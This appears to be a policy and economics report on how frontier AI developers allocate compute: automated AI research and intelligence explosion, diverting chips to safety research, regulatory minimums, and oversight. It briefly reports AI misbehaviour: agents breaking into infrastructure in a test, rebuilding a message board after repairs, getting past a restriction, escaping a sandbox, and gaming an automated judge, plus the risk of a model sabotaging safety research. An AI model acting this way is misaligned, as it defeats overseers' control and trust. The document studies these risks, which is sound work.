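Shared faults can do less damage over time when a fault found in a few instances is corrected in all of them. Suppose a company tries copies of an AI agent on ten servers before using them on another 990. If something in the trial triggers a shared fault, the company loses ten servers but can correct the fault before it affects the rest. A trial of ten human technicians would reveal little about the habits of another 990. The trial helps most when the trigger appears early.

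OpenAI's follow-up tests give some support to this argument. The company found that when it ran its models with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product, their tendency to break into infrastructure during the same kind of cybersecurity test could fall more than 100-fold. OpenAI could apply such a change to every agent without retraining the model. The result comes from OpenAI itself and concerns a kind of failure it already knew about.

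The repairs that began on 5 July were less successful. They closed one route and cleared the message board, but the models still tended to look for other routes, and by 8 July the agents had built a new board. A correction can remove a shared fault only if it fixes the cause. A hurried correction can also add a new fault to every copy, so it needs a staged release too, unless waiting would do more harm.

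The company could limit the size of a shared failure by running 500 agents on one model and 500 on another. Suppose each model has its own shared fault with a 0.1% chance of appearing each day. The company would still expect to lose an average of one server a day. It would lose 500 servers about once every 500 days, but all 1,000 only about once in a million days. If it had to withdraw one model, it could keep running the agents on the other. However, it would have to evaluate, connect and monitor two models instead of one. The million-day figure assumes that the two models fail independently. If one in twenty of each model's failures came from a weakness they shared, all 1,000 servers would fail together about once every 20,000 days, or 55 years.

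## Could moving computing power into AI research speed up AI progress abruptly?

A developer that can run many copies of a model can use them for AI research. If the copies do this research well, their results improve the next model, which does the research even better. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

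The argument depends on how quickly a developer can reassign its chips. A developer might switch half a training cluster to running a finished model in ten minutes, and could give the new instances research tasks within days. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can use better software almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Some software improvements don't need a new training run. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously made several of the changes that let the company get more output from the same hardware. A developer can use such gains to run more research agents.

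Experts disagree about how likely such an acceleration is. But those at a July 2025 workshop, described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, agreed that automated AI research could cause "major strategic surprise" and that the possibility justified preparing early.

### Davidson's version

Tom Davidson, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence before GPT-5 existed, imagined a GPT-6 as good at AI research as the average OpenAI researcher. He estimated that OpenAI would have enough compute to run it on tens of millions of tasks at once. The company had hundreds of research staff, so its research workforce would grow about 100,000-fold. His best guess was that within a year, AI could be capable enough to overthrow humanity easily.

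He expected each model to be somewhat better than the last, without a sudden break in the trend, but he thought new models would arrive much faster. Less capable models would already have sped up research by then. He noted that developers could choose not to use AI in this way, and thought they would be more cautious if they had made specific, verifiable commitments to pause in advance.

The GPT-6 that OpenAI released in September 2026 doesn't match the one Davidson imagined. According to Chan and colleagues, it fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. But Davidson's argument only requires that some model eventually reach the level he imagined, whatever its name or release date.

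### Experiments need the same chips

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of compute. Inference Magazine argues that this compute, rather than the number of researchers, limits progress at the leading developers. Copies of an AI system that does research would compete with experiments for chips. The magazine says that if the copies' ideas were only as good as those of the best human researchers, a developer would do best to run no copies.

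Economists can represent this trade-off with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. Let *E* be the compute used for experiments and *L* the amount of research labour, human or AI, with both equal to 1 at the start. If they have equal weight, research output is

*Y* = (½*E*ᵐ + ½*L*ᵐ)^(1/*m*), with *m* = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, the same measure of replaceability that Demirer and colleagues estimated for code and human effort. When σ is below 1, extra researchers are a poor replacement for missing experiments, and untested ideas accumulate for lack of chips. When σ is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for the shortfall, perhaps by designing smaller experiments or predicting which are worth running. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *Y* = √(*EL*).

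Suppose a developer moves half its experiment compute to running AI researchers, which raises research labour 100-fold. *E* falls to 0.5 and *L* rises to 100. The table also shows the result of taking the same number of chips from customers instead, and the share of experiment compute the developer should move to get the most research done. The last two columns assume that each chip moved adds the same amount of labour.

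| Elasticity | Output after moving half the experiment compute | Output if the chips come from customers | Best share of experiment compute to move | Output at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6% | 1.8 |
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 50% | 7 |
| 2 | 29 | 30 | 99% | 50 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, having a hundred times the labour does not raise output, because the lost experiments cancel the gain. The developer would do better to move only 6% of its experiment compute, which would give it 13 times as much labour and raise output by about 75%. At an elasticity of 2, it should stop nearly all its experiments and use the compute to run more copies.

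Taking chips from customers weakens the objection because experiments can continue as before. It costs revenue. Most of the output in the table's second row doesn't depend on whether the chips come from customers or experiments, but at 0.5, taking them from customers produces a doubling instead of no gain. OpenAI could probably take more chips from customers than Anthropic, which already spends most of its compute budget on research, training and internal use.

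The sevenfold increase in output also depends on giving compute and labour equal weight. Inference Magazine quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini team who guessed that the programme would be "maybe five times faster" with ten times the compute. With σ at 1, that guess implies weights of about 0.7 for compute and 0.3 for labour. Moving half the experiment compute would then raise output about 2.5-fold.

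### Estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily compute can replace researchers, from the choices of four developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. If a developer can easily replace researchers with compute, it should buy much more compute per researcher when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. Whitfill and Wu therefore compared the ratio of compute to staff with the ratio of wages to compute prices.

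Two ways of measuring compute gave opposite results. With the ordinary measure, σ was about 2.6. Computing had become far cheaper relative to wages, and developers had shifted their spending towards it. When compute was measured by how many experiments a developer could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was about −0.1. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The price of these near-full-size experiments had risen faster than wages because the largest models kept growing.

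In the example with equal weights, research output would rise about 34-fold if the elasticity were 2.6 and fall by half if it were zero.

The data are too limited to show which answer is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong.

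Later work has not resolved the question. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They say a software-driven explosion looks impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI researchers might get better at it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI could take over human research tasks, but leaves limits on experiment compute to future research.

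Guesses from people close to the work fall between Whitfill and Wu's two answers. In a survey for the system card of Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that gain, or about a 40-fold increase in productivity. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. It also estimates that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model implies a figure of around eight times.

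With equal weights and unchanged experiment compute, those three figures correspond to elasticities of about 0.51, 0.75 and 0.6. At those values, moving half the experiment compute to gain 100 times the labour would multiply output by 1 to 2.5. Even that may be too high, because the guesses are about researchers who each work faster, whereas extra copies working in parallel may duplicate one another's work.

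A developer could measure the elasticity much better than outsiders can. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026) suggest randomly varying how much labour and experiment compute research teams get, with AI agents as the labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper method would be to ask the developer's managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

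### From one jump to a lasting acceleration

Moving chips produces a single jump in research output. Progress keeps accelerating after that only if better models add research labour faster than new ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues describe this with a standard formula from the economics of innovation. If *A* is the quality of AI software, then

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *L*^λ

where β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find and λ measures how much extra labour helps. Once AI does all the research, they assume that labour grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), so it rises over time if λ is larger than β.

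Estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three areas of AI research average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these averages, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, as recent doublings of training efficiency have, the next three would take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

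By then software quality would double in less than two weeks, so it would double at least three times during a six-week safety evaluation like the one in the flaw-finding example. The developer might replace the model before the testers finished evaluating it.

This calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out the initial jump from reassigning chips, which could shorten all the doublings. It also leaves out limits on compute and data, which could lengthen them or stop the acceleration. For two of the three research areas, the estimate's 90% interval includes values at which progress would slow down. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from more chips.

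The acceleration could also be abrupt but short. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" if AI is much better at improving some parts of model development than others. Suppose two steps each use half the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, total compute falls by 45%. Improving that step alone could never cut the original total by more than half, so larger savings would require improving the other step too.

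They think the acceleration is more likely to begin in work where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as software and mathematics, than in less orderly fields. An outsider looking at the wider economy could miss it completely. But computers can often check the work of finding security flaws too, so dangerous abilities could be among the first to improve suddenly.

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to judge whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself, so that progress would keep accelerating even if staff and compute stopped growing. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. Historically, efficiency has grown roughly in step with research effort, so the feedback can sustain itself only if a 4.5-point gain roughly doubles that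 effort. That works out at 15% more research output for each point.

They put the actual figure at about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from AI. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported had all come since then, it would amount to about 9% a point, compounded. Meeting the 15% threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over those 16 points.

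Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But the 9% is an average over a period when AI became much more useful for research, so the latest points may have added more than the early ones. Even if the feedback has not yet crossed the threshold, it could do so soon.

### What developers reported in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4, where AI "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the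 work, but no area had reached AL5.

Anthropic also said that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. These are the company's own figures. It rated the work using internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today, the company acknowledged that there is no standard method for doing this and that using AI to judge AI-generated work carries risks.

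The index measures how much work AI does, which can rise much faster than AI progress. If research tasks are also poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of substitution below 1), the tasks that still need people or scarce compute will limit overall progress. Meanwhile, people supervise a smaller share of the work AI does. Each week, an automated system at Anthropic flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity for further review, and only about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person.

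The most direct evidence that compute is moving into AI-led research comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which reports that the share of research compute used to run coding models for the company's staff grew 100-fold in the six months to July. OpenAI didn't publish the share, but it must have started at 1% or less to grow that much. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would barely affect experiments, while a rise from 0.5% to 50% would be close to the reallocation in the example. OpenAI cautions that such figures don't measure research progress.

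The models are also getting better at AI research. On OpenAI's internal test of research debugging, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68.3%, compared with 50% for GPT-5.5, though debugging is only one part of research.

In an outside assessment of Anthropic in October 2026, METR estimated that the pace of progress there had about doubled, according to a summary by Globaia. If so, either AI was helping far more than in April, or Anthropic had overestimated how much help a doubling would require. More compute could also explain part of the speedup, since Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. Doubling the pace is well short of an explosion, but in Chan and colleagues' scenario, progress is also only a little over twice as fast as at the start after three doublings, which take more than ten months.

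### Who would notice?

A sudden shift of computing power into AI research would show most clearly in a developer's own records of which jobs its chips are running. Staff who manage those chips could see it within minutes. Research managers would notice next, as the number of agents grew and experiments waited longer to start. Outsiders would have to rely on less direct signs.

| Sign | Who could see it | Other possible causes |
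|---|---|---|
| More chips running research agents | The developer, and outside evaluators with access to its records | A temporary project |
| Tighter usage limits or slower service | Customers | A rise in demand, as at Anthropic in March 2026 |
| Much less compute needed for the same ability | The developer first, and others later through lower prices | Cheaper chips or a price war |
| Test scores rising above their trend | Anyone, once the model is public | An unusually large training run |
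| Higher rents for chips | Anyone | More customers, or delays in new data centres |

Several of these signs would be missing if the developer took the chips from its own experiments. Customers would get the same service, and the data centre would use about the same amount of electricity. A cloud supplier might find it hard to tell agents doing research from agents serving customers. Company accounts wouldn't help much. The estimate of Anthropic's spending from its prospectus combines training, research and internal use, and investors see such figures months later.

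Test scores are public but hard to interpret. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Mythos Preview, which was released two months after Opus 4.6 and scored about 8 points higher on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Progress had sped up 1.9-fold if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, or 4.3-fold if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, warns that a single jump may come from an increase in training compute too large to sustain. He suggests also watching revenue and compute prices, since the price of renting compute should rise if algorithms improve quickly while the supply of chips grows slowly.

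Developers also use new models internally before they release them. METR's measure of progress at Anthropic was higher than the company's published one, mainly because it included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, and that measuring the speedup takes evidence from inside the companies.

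Governments mostly lack that evidence. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in a developer's own research or don't specify what to report. They propose that developers regularly report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, how much AI contributes to the research, and how fast algorithms are improving. These reports would need to be frequent to catch a sudden shift. A developer that reported every quarter could move its chips to AI research the day after one report and do nearly three months of AI-led research before the next.

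Evaluators who work inside the company could notice such a change sooner. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic has said it will bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access to systems and data comparable to its own employees'. METR's assessment shows the value of such access, but also how much still depends on the developer. METR published it on 5 November, within weeks of the period it covered, but said the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Anthropic had also dropped one planned check, of how it divided compute between improving its models' capabilities and safety, before METR reached any conclusions on it.

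## Can computing power be redirected to safety research and defence in time to matter?

A developer that can switch half its training chips to AI research within minutes could switch them to safety research, or to repairing software, just as quickly. This is the main argument that surge capacity lowers risk. If a new model makes it easier to break into computers, its developer can run thousands of copies to find weak points before criminals do. If the model misbehaves, the developer can run hundreds of experiments to learn why.

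How much redirected computing power helps depends on which steps need it. Suppose defenders need 20 weeks to search a set of programs for flaws, 10 weeks to write fixes and another 10 to get users to install them. Ten times the compute might shorten the search to 2 weeks, but users would still be exposed until week 22. If criminals get an equally capable model in week 15, more chips alone won't protect those users.

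### A precedent from 2020

In March 2020, the White House science office, the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and IBM set up the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium in about a week to give researchers free time on supercomputers and commercial clouds. It began with 16 systems with a combined capacity of about 330 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second), and later grew to 43 members and about 600 petaflops. The later capacity is roughly that of 10,000 H100s at the high numerical precision that scientific simulations often need.

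The consortium could start quickly because the machines were already running and the laboratories already had staff who knew how to share them. Researchers sent proposals to a single address, and a panel of experts selected the best and matched each one to a suitable machine, usually within days. More than 100 projects received computing time. Some simulated the virus's proteins or searched for molecules that might block them, and a team at Duke University modelled how two patients could share a ventilator.

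A lack of compute rarely delayed treatments, however. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their vaccine about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, before the consortium existed. Testing and manufacturing took until December. Dexamethasone, the first drug shown to reduce deaths, was an old steroid that a clinical trial found to be effective. A supercomputer can suggest a thousand candidate drugs in a week, but researchers still have to test them in patients and wait for the results.

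AI safety research can make better use of extra chips. Many of its experiments consist of training or running models, so more chips can speed up the testing as well as the search for ideas. But the consortium's members were mostly lending machines built for public research, while a frontier developer would have to take chips from paying customers or from its next model.

### Early access for defenders

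Developers have tried this most directly in cybersecurity. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave access to its Mythos Preview model, before any public release, to selected organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic said that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenAI's Daybreak programme similarly gives approved defenders access to cyber abilities that the company restricts for the public.

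When Project Glasswing began, maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, partly because many of the reports were new. Many widely used programs also depend on a few maintainers, some of them volunteers, who have to confirm each report, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else.

Suppose the flaw-finding company's agents find 4,000 genuine flaws in their first month, 800 of them serious, and the maintainers can repair 40 a week. If criminals get a comparable model six months later, the maintainers will have repaired 1,040 flaws by then. Those would include only about 208 of the serious ones if the maintainers took the reports in the order they arrived, but all 800 if they could tell at the start which flaws were serious. The company would therefore do better to use its extra compute to rank the reports and draft repairs than to find another 4,000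 flaws.

Even then, a repair protects only the people who install it. Once maintainers publish a repair, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, and then attack machines that still run the old one. AI makes this comparison faster too. Early access helps most with software that updates itself, and least with hospital equipment or factory controls that someone has to take out of service to update.

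Defenders have one lasting advantage because a single repair can protect every user of a program, while an attacker has to break into each target. Flaws that defenders miss when using an AI model will remain, but attackers using the same model will tend to miss them too.

### AI agents as safety researchers

Anthropic has also tested whether copies of its models can do safety research themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a trial, published by the company in April 2026, in which nine agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a common forum. The agents studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgement, as people may have to do with AI more capable than themselves. A strong model usually does worse when it learns from a weaker model's answers than from correct ones. The agents closed 97% of that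 gap, while two human researchers closed 23% after working on it for a week.

The agents worked for 800 hours in total, or about 89 hours each, so they finished in roughly the same number of days as the people. But they put in about ten times as many hours, assuming each person worked a 40-hour week. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how much a developer can get done in a week than of whether the agents or the people are better researchers.

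The trial used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per hour of an agent's work. Anthropic spent about that much on compute every half minute in the first half of 2026. The company could afford thousands of such projects, so something other than compute must limit how many are worth running.

A shortage of suitable problems is probably one limit. In the trial, people had chosen the problem and each idea got a numerical score, so the agents could try something, check the score and try again. Many safety questions have no such score. For example, counting correct answers can't show whether a model is hiding a harmful goal, because a model that hides one well will look the same as a model that has none. Agents can also raise a score in ways that defeat its purpose, as GPT-5.5 did when its attractive pictures fooled an automated judge.

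Another limit is the time people need to check the results. If an expert needs 20 hours to examine one project's methods and repeat its main experiment, 100 projects would take 2,000 hours, or 50 working weeks. The developer could have other agents do the checking, but this is risky if they share the weaknesses of the agents that did the research. A sufficiently capable model with harmful goals might also sabotage the research or train its successor to share those goals. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes delaying this danger by keeping the newest models out of AI research.

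Some safety work needs much less human judgement. An agent can repeat a known test on every new version of a model or generate thousands of situations in which the model might misbehave, and people can check a sample of the results. A developer could expand such work within a day if it had written the tests and reserved the chips in advance.

### What developers have promised and what they spend

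OpenAI made the best-known promise to set aside compute for safety in July 2023, before these tools existed. It pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be spent over four years on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible within a year, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike said the team had struggled to get compute, and unnamed sources told reporters that it never received the promised share.

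The wording would have weakened the pledge even if OpenAI had kept it, because a promise based on the compute a company has on one date covers a shrinking share as the company grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. If that is close to what it had secured in July, a fifth would be about 21,000, or 1.2% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. The true figure could be several times higher, because "secured" may include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

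Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its research compute went to safety work in a sample week, according to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the dates as 13 to 20 July. Anthropic calls the figure conservative because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. At least two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, so if that week was typical, safety work received roughly 4% of the total.

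The estimate doesn't measure all the effort Anthropic puts into safety, since some safety work needs little compute. But it is far below what Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called for in 2024, when they asked for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to change if developers coordinated to slow down, which implies that competition is one reason the share is low.

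Developers do move resources to safety after something goes wrong. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's new monitoring of its agents also uses some of its compute. The company responded quickly to a danger that had already appeared, but research that takes a year to produce results has to start before the incident.

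### Proposals to require a minimum share

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, proposes that the US government set minimum shares of compute that AI developers must devote to certain uses. In its example, a developer would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making its models more capable. The safety minimum is about six times the share for safety research that Anthropic's figures imply.

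The large share for customers lets the developer keep earning revenue while it slows down, but it also leaves some loopholes. A customer could use the model to produce training material and sell it back to the developer, or the developer could train on records of how customers use the model. The AI Futures Project would prohibit both and give outside auditors the same kind of access as trusted employees.

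The auditors would also have to stop developers from labelling ordinary research as safety work. The AI Futures Project thinks the distinction between the two is too difficult for a regulator to enforce, because most research will probably be a mixture of both. It would instead require developers to publish the code and results of everything they do with their safety compute, with limited exceptions. A developer that used this compute to make its models more capable would then be using its own resources on work that its competitors could also benefit from.

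But publication could make the research less useful. A developer that doesn't want to reveal how its best model works may run its safety experiments on an older or simpler one. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5% and adjust the rules before raising it. That share is low enough to do little harm if developers spent it all on capability.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, prefers to wait for evidence of danger. In August 2026 it responded to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. IFP proposed defining in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a developer crossed one of those thresholds, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to other work, such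 as serving customers, developing new applications, making models safer or strengthening society's defences.

This would burden developers less than a permanent minimum if the danger never appears, and IFP says that even a "paced" developer might improve its models much faster than developers do today. The approach depends on the government noticing that a developer has crossed a threshold. Currently, a developer could do months of AI-led research before anyone outside knew. IFP would address this partly by giving the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year and creating a consortium to develop ways to verify how companies use their chips.

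### Gan's model of who should give up compute

Both proposals leave open how much of the extra safety compute should come from customers and how much from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines this choice with a mathematical model of one developer. The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Without regulation, the developer gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and takes 18 months to reach the model's end point.

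The pace of progress is proportional to the square root of the compute used for capability research, so halving that compute lowers the pace to about 71% instead of 50%. Better models also speed up the research, and the developer's total compute doubles every six months. A developer that falls behind therefore has more chips for the later stages, which makes up for part of the delay. If capability research gets a constant share *x*, development takes

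12 × log₂(1 + 1.83/√(*x*/0.5)) months

With a share of 50%, this gives 18 months. With 25%, it gives about 22.

Safety research produces knowledge that reduces the danger from every later model. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no compute of its own, because staff learn from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share *s*. Compared with a share of 5%, the speed of learning is

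½ + ½√(*s*/0.05)

Doubling the safety share therefore speeds up learning by only 21%, and giving safety research every chip would speed it up 2.7-fold.

Taking compute from customers doesn't delay new models, but customers get less service until development ends. Taking it from capability research delays each new model, which gives safety researchers longer to prepare. The delay also means that the world spends longer with each dangerous model and customers wait longer for better ones. On balance, under Gan's assumptions, a unit of compute taken from capability research reduces the danger by 25% more than one taken from customers.

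It can also take more service away from customers. The chips used for capability research become available for other work when development ends, so a delay postpones their release. How much service customers lose depends on whether those chips can serve them. Gan compares the sources by how much danger each removes per unit of service lost.

| Source of extra safety compute | Danger removed per unit of service lost |
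|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if all its chips can later serve customers | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if none of them can | 0.111 |

Extra safety compute can be taken equally well from customers or from capability research if customers will receive 63.5% of all compute once development ends. If they will receive more, it is better to take it from customers. If they will receive less, some should also come from capability research. Customers would receive 95% if all the research chips could serve them and 45% if none could. Their share would probably be nearer to 95% at a developer with Anthropic's software for moving work between different kinds of chip.

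The 63.5% threshold depends on how much compute capability research starts with and how quickly extra service loses value to customers. If research starts with more than 64% of compute, it should contribute no matter how many of its chips customers can use later. Gan notes that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, which suggests taking the compute from research. But that 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so research's share could be below 64%. Gan's baseline assumes that four times the service is worth twice as much to customers. If it were worth only 1.4 times as much, the threshold would rise to 240%, so research should always contribute.

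### From a 75% risk to 51%

Gan also estimates how much the extra safety compute would help. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe, meaning that people permanently lose control of AI, is 75% at full speed. It falls to 51% if customers give up 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months.

To get this result, the developer has to move the compute early. It starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and cuts that share in stages, back to 5% by the halfway point. If it instead holds the share at 14.8% throughout, with the same loss to customers, the risk falls only to 57.7%. Knowledge gained early is worth more because it protects against everything that comes later. Customers also lose less when compute is diverted early, because the developer has fewer chips and its models are less useful.

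The starting figure of 75% is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project's proposal, where it illustrates how a regulator might use such estimates. If the risk at full speed were 25%, the same policy would lower it to 14%. Gan's calculations use cumulative hazard, *H*, which is the danger added up over the whole period. The chance of catastrophe is then 1 − e⁻ᴴ. The policy cuts *H* by about half whether the starting risk is 75% or 25%.

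That cut depends on how productive safety research is. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), acknowledges that nobody has measured this. Gan sets the productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. The 40% also comes from the AI Futures Project, but there it is the risk under a system of risk assessments, not a pause. At the resulting rate, safety researchers with 5% of compute halve the danger of later models every eight months. If safety research is much less productive than that, moving compute to it will achieve much less.

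The model also assumes that the danger ends when development does. In a variant where the danger continues, devoting a constant share of computing power to safety, with the same loss to customers, leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe. The 51% is therefore best read as an illustration of how the timing of safety work could matter, not as a forecast. A regulator couldn't use it to decide how many chips to move.

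The AI Futures Project, by contrast, would rather slow development late, when the danger is greatest and more capable AI can help with safety research. Gan's reason for moving safety compute early could fail if improving models raised the productivity of safety research more than about threefold over the whole period. The automated safety trial makes a large improvement seem possible, at least for problems with a clear score, but whether it would extend to the hardest problems is unknown.

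Gan's formula also gives a rough estimate of how much the AI Futures Project's minimum shares would delay development. If capability research fell from 50% of compute to 5%, development would take about 33 months instead of 18. The AI Futures Project assumes that some safety work would also improve capability, by as much as another 5% of compute for capability research would. Development would then take about 28 months. Gan allows a delay of at most 12 months, to represent a rival that could otherwise overtake. The first delay, about 15 months, would exceed that limit, but the second, about 10 months, would fall just within it.

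Even moving every chip to safety research wouldn't produce immediate protection. In the companion paper, a regulator wants to keep the monthly risk below a limit close to 1%, and the most capable model would exceed that limit about 57-fold without new safety knowledge. Its danger would have to be halved nearly six times. With all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. A developer could move the chips in ten minutes, but it would need to start the research more than a year before the model arrived. The faster pace of development that METR found at Anthropic would leave even less time.

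### Safety work that also improves capability

Training a model to follow its instructions more reliably over a long task is safety work, because it makes the model less likely to exceed its permissions. OpenAI did this kind of training after its long-running agents got past a restriction. The training also makes the model more useful, and customers will pay for that. A developer that moves compute to safety to reduce risk may therefore speed up development of its next model.

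Safety work that also improves capability can be worthwhile if it lowers the danger by more than the faster progress raises it, but it makes a fixed rule hard to design. Gan tests 13 sets of assumptions about how safety research works and asks how much worse a rule chosen in advance would do than one chosen with full knowledge. When safety work doesn't improve capability, choosing in advance adds at most 0.28 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe compared with choosing with full knowledge. When it does, the rule can be several points worse. In one case, knowing whether safety work also improves capability would remove a worst-case error of 5.9 points, while knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it at all. These results apply only to the simple rules and assumptions that Gan tested, but they suggest that a regulator should find out early how much safety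 and capability work overlap.

The overlap also lets a developer raise its reported safety share without moving any chips. Suppose it uses 1,000 chips for research, 60 of them mainly for safety and 140 for work that serves safety and capability equally. It reports a safety share of 6% if it counts the shared work as capability, as Anthropic does, and 20% if it counts that work as safety. Both figures are defensible, so a legal minimum for the safety share needs a rule for counting shared work.

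A cloud company can often see whether a customer is training a model or running one. This doesn't show whether the customer is doing safety research, because safety researchers do both and the chips behave the same way whatever the purpose of the experiment. To find out the purpose, an auditor has to read the code, examine the results or interview the staff.

Developers don't yet keep the records that would make this easy. Gan points out that Anthropic plans its compute as a whole instead of by individual job, and that its 6% estimate relied on best-effort labels for a single week. METR's outside assessment didn't check how compute was divided, because Anthropic had dropped that planned check. The voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for independent auditors but sets no amount of compute for safety research.

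A developer could start by requiring researchers to state the purpose of each large job before it runs, with a separate category for work that serves both safety and other purposes. Outside auditors could then examine a random sample in detail. If they checked 200 jobs and disagreed with the label on 30, they could estimate that about 15% of all the labels were doubtful and see whether the errors mostly exaggerated the safety share. The developer would still have to decide how to treat small jobs, because researchers could avoid the requirement by splitting up larger ones.

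## How fast can an AI system be stopped or replaced when something goes wrong?

A developer that already runs a model can usually switch it off within hours, while safety research may need more than a year to make a future model less dangerous. A full shutdown may not be necessary. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five kinds of restriction for a model that proves dangerous after release: blocking certain users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing a feature or ability, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down.

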